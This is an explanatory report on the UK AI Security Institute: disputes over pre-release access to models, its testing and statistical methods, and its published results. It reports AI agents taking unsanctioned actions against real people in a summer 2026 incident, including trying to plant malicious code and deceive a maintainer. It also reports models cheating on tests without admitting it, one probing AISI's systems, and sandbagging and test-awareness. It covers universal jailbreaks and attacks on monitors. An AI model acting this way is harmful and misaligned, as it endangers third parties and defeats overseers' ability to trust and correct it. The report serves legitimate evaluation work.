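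Britain had no comparable lever, and the companies its testers relied on now had to think about what Washington would allow.

### The model Anthropic withheld

In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability.

Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The Financial Times reported, and other outlets repeated, that comparable American organisations got the model for testing before launch but AISI did not. The Next Web calls this the first time a developer had kept any major model from AISI before launch, while *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says only that it was the first time for an Anthropic model. The narrower claim is safer, given the reports of missing access in 2024.

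Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out. In its launch post, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The post suggests that the US government had some say in who got the model, but does not establish that it told Anthropic to leave AISI out. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get the new version either, and received only the older Mythos 5 that month.

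British ministers avoided a public argument. Asked about the report in Parliament, Prime Minister Andy Burnham talked generally about AI's risks and benefits for national security. The Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that British officials privately feared that only Washington would review frontier models.

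The Astra test was good evidence that American companies had not all cut AISI off, but it was less reassuring about Mythos 5.1. A tester without early access to a public model can at least buy access after launch and send it prompts. Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved partners, so AISI needed permission to test it even after release.

Analysts disagreed about whether Anthropic's decision on one model would be repeated. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come". He argued that the American government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". The more hopeful view was that the decision was a one-off about an unusually dangerous model. The Next Web suggested looking at the next launch to see which view was right.

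### The White House request and its reversal

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the following day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

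A senior American official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The official also pointed out that the developers were American, and said the White House had followed the same policy with "every new frontier model".

The first explanation is somewhat persuasive. The country that first gets a model very good at finding software flaws can repair its own systems before anyone else can use the model against them. AISI's record could also have worried the Americans, because Mythos 5 had taken actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs during AISI's own tests that summer. No official is on record giving that reason, but *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, linked the request to wider concern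 about AI and cybersecurity.

But the security argument is a stronger reason to limit wide distribution than to withhold a model from one allied government's testers. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos in June. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, Britain and the United States had also pledged to advance the partnership between their two institutes, including on understanding "the most advanced model capabilities". A delay is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that pledge.

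The second explanation is harder to assess. Only three weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The official's claim about "every" model could still be true if American testers saw Astra first, because the policy was for the US to review models first, not to exclude Britain permanently. But if the US review ends on launch day, AISI gets no time with the unreleased model, even though nobody has refused it access.

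Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have gone along with the request so far. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. OpenAI, which also received the request, declined to comment to Bloomberg, and no published account shows that it withheld a particular model because of the request.

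On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, reports that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Butcher, also drawing on the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. The administration gave no public reason for it.

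The Politico and Telegraph stories appeared seventeen days apart, but the restriction may have lasted for a different length of time. The White House made its request some time before Politico learned of it, and may have dropped it before the Telegraph learned that it had. Accounts also disagree about how firm the restriction was. Reuters and Politico describe a request, while Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. He may be right, but the model came out more than three weeks before the first report of the request, and Anthropic has not confirmed the connection.

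### Access since October

The reversal allowed developers to share models with AISI but did not require them to. Butcher described access to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind models as "reinstated", a slightly stronger claim than that of Reuters, which said only that developers could share them.

It is also unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Ticong reported that neither Anthropic nor AISI would say in September whether British testers would get the model later. AISI published new work on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, while the request was apparently still in force, but OpenAI had already released that model.

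Between the reversal and 26 October, AISI published updates on biological AI tools, good practice for developers and its investigation of Mythos 5. None described a test of a newly released frontier model. The period is only two weeks and AISI does not publish all its work, so this is only weak evidence that access was slow to return. A dated account, from AISI or a developer, of a pre-release test after 11 October would confirm that the permission had led to testing.

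## How does an institute test a model, and how far can the results be trusted?

An institute tests a model by designing tasks based on a feared harm, running the model on them several times and measuring how far it gets. When the model succeeds, the result is good evidence that it can do those tasks under the test's conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model too little computing power, too few attempts or a faulty setup.

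### One test from start to finish

One example is AISI's "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The concern is that a model could take over an organisation's network with little human help. AISI has tested for parts of this ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". These challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticises them for lacking realism and representing defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, simulated networks designed around its own modelling of AI risks.

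Testers also need something they can count, which here is the 32 steps from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the steps span four subnets (separate sections of a network), the systems are deliberately vulnerable, and the model starts with access to the network. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model can break into a network from outside.

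A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the 20-hour human baseline as an estimate, so it is a better guide to the size of the task than to exactly how a model compares with a professional.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out a model's full ability. They connect the model to a "scaffold", software that lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's usual methods. When an attempt grows too long for the model to keep in view, the model summarises the earlier part and continues. In the cyber tests, the model is told whether it has finished the task but gets no hints about partial progress. Each attempt at The Last Ones can use up to 100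 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI gives the strongest models ten attempts and records how many of the 32 steps they complete in each. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The average distinguishes a model that gets stuck near the start from one that nearly succeeds. But the steps may not be equally hard, so completing 22 of 32 doesn't mean that a model is 69% of the way to taking over a network.

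AISI concluded from this result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

### The error after ten attempts

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has a measured success rate of 30%, but its true rate could easily be 15% or 50%. The usual margin of error is ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of attempts. This formula works well with thousands of attempts but badly with ten. If a model fails all ten times, for example, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though ten failures can't prove that the model never succeeds.

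Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend two alternatives for small samples. The Wilson interval covers all the true success rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about the likely rates and updates it with the results. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals from 15 samples contained the true value about 96% of the time, compared with 69% for intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the existing results.

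These are the 95% Wilson intervals for some possible results:

| Result | Measured success rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

The second and third rows match the results for the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The newer version succeeded twice as often, but two models that both had a true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also finished a second AISI range, which the older one could not, and this is better evidence of improvement.

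The intervals also cover only the variation between attempts at the same network. Ten attempts at The Last Ones all test the model on one network, and another network with different weaknesses might be much easier or harder for it. More attempts at The Last Ones would not reduce that uncertainty.

### How few attempts and small budgets understate ability

Suppose a model can complete an attack 10% of the time. A tester who makes five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing no successes, and one who makes ten has a 35% chance. Reducing the chance of missing the ability to 4% takes about 30 attempts. An attacker with the same model could keep trying, and would have a 90% chance of at least one success after 22 attempts.

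A small computing budget makes this worse by lowering the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. In ten attempts, testers would have a 60% chance of seeing no success with the smaller budget, but only a 3% chance with the larger one. A team using the smaller budget would therefore probably report that the model couldn't do the task, while a team using the larger one would almost certainly report that it could.

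AISI's results show the same pattern. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in one set of cyber tests only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could achieve an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could achieve the same rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours.

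The larger budget isn't very expensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average cost was around $10 per attempt, so five attempts at each of the 71 challenges in its capture-the-flag suite would cost roughly $3,500 per model. Knowing when to stop is the problem, because a score that is still rising at the limit is only a lower bound on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend that testers publish a curve of performance against the amount of computing used, instead of a single score. AISI has begun to test at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

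More computing doesn't always help. On a set of medical questions, all the models stopped improving within the usual budget. A generous setup can also overstate ability. In one version of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct and let them submit up to 999 answers. This setup is reasonable for a cyberattack, where the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, but a patient asking a medical question gets no such feedback.

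Models can also score well by cheating, which means reaching the goal in a way the testers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can catch some of it by reading transcripts, the records of what a model did, but there are often far too many to read by hand. AISI staff analysed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found problems that a pass rate would hide, including refusals and faulty tools, which give a model the same zero as a lack of skill.

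### Testing safeguards

Developers usually protect a model with several layers of safeguards. According to AISI, a company can train the model to refuse, monitor its use in real time, and give only vetted users access to more advanced or less restricted versions. Testers learn little about the whole system by testing the model alone, because a monitor may block an answer that the model produces.

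One of AISI's main measures is how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* uses the term for a general way around a model's safeguards, rather than a trick that works for one question. The time roughly indicates how much work the first attacker would have to do. If it rises from ten minutes to ten hours, most casual users will give up, but a determined group may not.

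Ratios can make progress look greater than it is. MLex (2025) reported that breaking in took AISI's testers 40 times longer than before, but how much that matters depends heavily on the starting point. It could mean an increase from ten minutes to less than seven hours, or from one hour to a full working week.

The measure also depends on who does the testing. AISI's experts have attacked many models and may be much faster than a newcomer, or slower than someone who has found a new technique. If they stop after 20 hours without success, they learn only that finding a jailbreak would take them more than 20 hours. The time covers only the first discovery. Once someone shares a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the gap.

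Human hours may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the searching, the cost of computing and the chance that the developer notices matter more than the hours a person spends.

### Inspect

AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, software that it wrote and made open-source in the spring of 2024. A tester defines the tasks, chooses a model and the tools it can use, and sets the scoring rules. Inspect then runs the exchange with the model and scores the answers, and it can use a second model to grade them. It can also run agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

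The main benefit of Inspect is that testers can change the model and keep everything else the same. McFadyen and colleagues used it to give six models the same scaffold, instructions and computing budgets, so differences in the scores were less likely to come from the setup. Small changes in method can have a large effect on results, as AISI noted when it took part in an international testing exercise.

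AISI has kept adding to the software. It released dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in August 2025. It later released Inspect Scout, which helps testers analyse transcripts. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook containing more of the systems behind its evaluations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools, but their source is AISI's own announcement of the playbook, which is not independent evidence. Even AISI is unlikely to know everyone who uses Inspect, because anyone can download it without asking. Wide use would make results easier to reproduce and compare, but it would not fix a badly designed task.

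### Limits of the tests, and what AISI is doing about them

AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) warned that evaluations were getting longer while fast release cycles left less time to run them. Ten full attempts by one model at The Last Ones, a single test range, can use a billion tokens.

AISI's tool optstop ends repeated trials once the estimate is precise enough and spends the effort on tasks where the result is still uncertain. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested it on an evaluation with 200 items and ten rounds. Optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, depending on the settings, without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when the success rate is near zero, where a rare success matters most. The tool should help with large sets of short tasks, but it will help less with a test like The Last Ones, where a single attempt can take a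 long time and ten attempts are already too few.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can work out this much has the information it would need to behave differently in a test, though the agent did not necessarily do so.

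A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that completes a network attack has shown that it can, even if it knew the network was fake, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model knows someone is watching. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that developers' training may simply have taught models to do well on the existing tests.

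Ability tests are still vulnerable to sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In December 2025 AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting it. Testers can also look for signs of it in transcripts, and in October 2026 AISI released Transect, which helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. None of this can rule out the possibility that a model recognised the test and left no trace of having done so.

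Models also outgrow tests quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI's forecasts have become outdated almost as quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then overtook the revised trend too. AISI now plans ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to the attack. These should be harder and more realistic, which would fix one of the main weaknesses of The Last Ones.

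Outside testers normally see little of how a developer trains a model or uses it internally, and this is the hardest limit for them to overcome. A model can cause trouble inside the company before any pre-release test begins. AISI acknowledged this on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, writing that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself" and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the document as technical guidance on gaps in the cycle of training and evaluation.

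The guidance sets out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. AISI hopes the work could later inform formal technical standards, but says explicitly that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. The guidance may therefore improve what companies do during training without making AISI any more able to check what they do. AISI has made a little progress on checking by attacking the internal monitors that some developers use to watch their own systems, and it published early lessons from this work in July 2026. The international network of institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice the same month.

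### The incident of summer 2026

In late July 2026, some of the agents AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models across 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

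In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. It was also testing them without the developers' cyber safeguards. These choices make a test a better measure of ability, but make it more dangerous and less like ordinary use. The nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, out of 43, are therefore a poor guide to how often the model would take such actions for a normal customer. AISI was also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

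The incident also exposed problems with the test as a measurement. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. A low score in those runs would have reflected the instructions more than the model. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond that scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. Some agents also used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent, although the usual error calculations assume that they are.

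AISI stopped the related evaluations within about an hour of the first alert on 28 July, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and changed how it designs evaluations and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

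AISI lost about two months of its riskiest cyber testing to the pause, but still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI said it would have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident, and that it was checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Those evaluations could contain more cases, because general security monitoring caught this one after the fact, and neither this test nor earlier ones had live monitoring designed to catch such behaviour.

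## What did the UK institute's published tests find?

In the spring of 2024, the models that AISI tested could solve hacking exercises written for high-school students. Two years later, one model took over a small simulated company network by itself. By 2025, the best models also outscored PhD-level scientists on AISI's chemistry and biology questions, and AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they attacked. But AISI has published results for only some of the models it has tested, often without naming them.

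### The first results, in May 2024

In its first published results, on 20 May 2024, AISI covered five publicly available language models and identified them only by colours.

The science test used over 600 private questions written by experts. Most of the models did about as well as people with PhDs or similar experience, who could search the web and take up to an hour per question. The human comparison was limited, though, because only two or three experts answered each question in three of the four subject areas.

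The models were much weaker at hacking and at working alone. The best ones solved more than half of 83 hacking challenges for high-school students but made little progress on 12 for university students. Two models completed 20% to 40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. Neither finished any of the tasks that could take an expert more than four hours.

One model answered up to 28% of AISI's harmful questions when testers made no attempt to trick it. When testers used simple attacks, all four models in this part of the exercise complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

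AISI gave each developer detailed findings about its own model. The public version was less useful, because a company choosing between the five models could not tell which was which.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The British and US institutes did name the models in their joint tests later in 2024. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published their results four weeks later in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their results 13 days later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both developers had the findings before they released the models.

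Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several existing ones. "Apprentice level" hacking tasks are suited to someone with one to three years' experience.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
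| US: improving an AI model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was a dramatic advance on these tests, and some of the gaps are tiny, such as the one between 32.5% and 35%, which is one challenge out of 40. The clearest new ability was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the comparison models could. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, so the testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors. A version that handled tools better might have scored higher.

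The UK institute's December cyber test used four comparison models, all of which it had also tested in November. None scored above 36% at apprentice level in November, but one scored 46% in December, on what appears to be the same set of 47 challenges. The most likely explanation is that the testers had improved the software around the models, though chance may account for some of the change. This ten-point rise, which involved no new model, is as large as most of the gaps between models in the table.

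Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, many of them already public. They published no safeguards results for o1. The US institute found that Sonnet mostly did much worse than human experts on biology research questions, but sometimes beat them when it had specialist software. The UK institute said only that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time".

OpenAI's safety document for o1 states that the two institutes tested the model but omits their results, so the joint publication was the main public source for those results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports that METR, another outside tester, also assessed the upgraded Sonnet.

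### The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025

AISI published its next broad set of results a year later, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. The report combined the results to show trends and again omitted the names of models and companies.

| Ability | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% |
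| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts, 2022 | 60% above experts |

AISI calculated its own doubling time only for the length of cyber tasks. It estimated eight months and treated this as an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster. For other fields, it reported success rates or comparisons with experts, and cited METR's finding that task lengths were growing in a broadly similar way in areas such as mathematics and programming.

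AISI tested models on the steps of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers without anyone telling it to. The best models were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to self-replicate in the real world. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that models had deliberately underperformed, and found none in which a model wrote down a plan to do so.

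#### Comparisons with scientists

Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience got only 38% of AISI's biology questions right. The best models scored 60% higher, or about 61%. On troubleshooting questions, which describe an experiment that has gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. By mid-2025, models were also better than experts at diagnosing problems from photographs of laboratory work.

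To study the steps between answering questions and making a weapon, AISI asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is probably large, though its size is uncertain. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with AI would have.

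AISI also confirmed in a laboratory that some of the instructions models wrote would work. It reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it didn't publish the numbers, and the people who used the model most may simply have been the most determined. Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still had difficulty assembling the design in the right order.

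#### The 40-fold difference in jailbreaking effort

AISI's best-known safeguards result compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers used a publicly known weakness to get the first model to answer a wide range of questions about biological misuse in ten minutes. Doing the same with the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak.

This is real progress, but it covers only two systems and the subject that developers defend most heavily. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and even well-defended models were often easier to break on other subjects. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and these produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

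More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

### Persuasion

Two weeks before the Trends Report, *Science* published a study of political persuasion by researchers from AISI and several universities. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models, covering 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

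How developers trained and instructed a model after its initial training had the greatest effect on its persuasiveness. The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that this later training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%. In *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, Beckwith wrote that even small open models could persuade effectively, and that tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than many people had feared. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

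The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which many voters would not do, so the experiments are better evidence of what models can do than of how they affect elections. In a separate AISI experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot became about as well informed as people who searched the internet. In AISI's survey, 32% of British chatbot users said they had researched election topics with a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election. That is about 13% of eligible voters.

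### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the pace of cyber progress

In 2026 AISI began to publish results for named models much faster. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI published a cyber evaluation of it six days later. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, and on average it got six steps further than the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

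AISI had tested an early checkpoint for its quick first report, and a newer one finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic's partners had been able to use this stronger version since 7 April. AISI's first report therefore understated the ability of the model those partners already had.

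OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that score in May, along with AISI's measurements of the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time with a fixed computing budget. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI revised its estimate of how long this measure takes to double from eight months to 4.7. At the new rate, tasks become almost six times as long in a year, rather than about three times.

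The faster estimate did not depend on any one model. When AISI left models out one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months. The tasks are a weaker basis for the estimate. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

By then those six tasks had also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six at every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five within the fixed budget and on the sixth with a larger one. The tasks were therefore too short to show how far the two models were ahead of the trend.

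### Open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, reach cyber abilities similar to those of frontier models four to seven months later. It put the lag at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. These estimates give defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare.

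Both ends of the headline range come from GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short cyber tasks, it matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of cyber ability, so it lagged there by more than the headline range.

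The US centre, then called CAISI, reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities to be close to those of GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier.

Price also matters to an attacker who wants to make many attempts. A full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to stop the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

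None of these tests could show how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview. Later that month, AISI and the US centre found that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 had nonetheless completed a simulated network attack. In October, AISI published more encouraging work on open-weight models that design proteins. It found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

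### Cheating and unsanctioned attacks

AISI's later publications are more about how models behave than about what they can do. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most did not admit it when asked. In one case, where a setup mistake had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems and set off a security alert. AISI regards its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

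Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it for the kind of unsanctioned behaviour seen in the incident that summer. Language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not harm anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such actions, so the result shows what Astra tried to do but overstates what it would achieve with the filters on.

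In May 2026 AISI warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening.

### What the tests added to other people's findings

Without AISI, the public would still have known that AI was getting much better at long technical tasks. METR was already measuring this for software, and AISI used METR's method for its own cyber estimates. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's 4.7. The agreement makes both estimates more credible, but it also means AISI's headline finding about the pace of progress largely confirmed a known trend.

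AISI's testing was more informative for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had restricted access to the model, and most outsiders could not check the company's claims. Developers' own tests were also hard to compare because companies often use different tasks and settings. AISI, which had no product to sell, tested models from rival companies on the same network attack.

In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The review used AISI's capture-the-flag tests and both its ranges, and Epoch AI lists the ranges among the tests that contributed most to the jump. The review therefore supports AISI's findings less than an independent study would, but it is good evidence that other researchers needed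 AISI's data.

AISI's results would have been easier to use if it had published them in tables. Epoch AI had to read many scores off AISI's charts. It also had to leave out the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, because AISI had not given the average number of steps.

Epoch AI also separated the ability to exploit a known software flaw from the ability to find one, which AISI's tests did not do. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In May, soon after the model's launch, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, so people may have found more flaws mainly because they were searching harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used the model, it found one minor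 flaw and raised four false alarms.

AISI's safeguards work is harder to replace than its work on the pace of AI progress. Outside researchers can attack public chatbots, but AISI worked with the leading companies and timed how long its experts took to break the safeguards on several of their systems. AISI withheld the models' names, which made the results much less useful to the public. A hospital or bank that read about the 40-fold difference between two models could not tell which was easier to break.

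### What AISI has not published

AISI has not published most of its testing up to the end of 2025, at least in a form that identifies the model. In December 2025 it wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It had tested over 30 models by then, but its blog had listed evaluations devoted to only five named ones: the upgraded Sonnet, o1, and three Claude models in a study of whether they behaved as intended.

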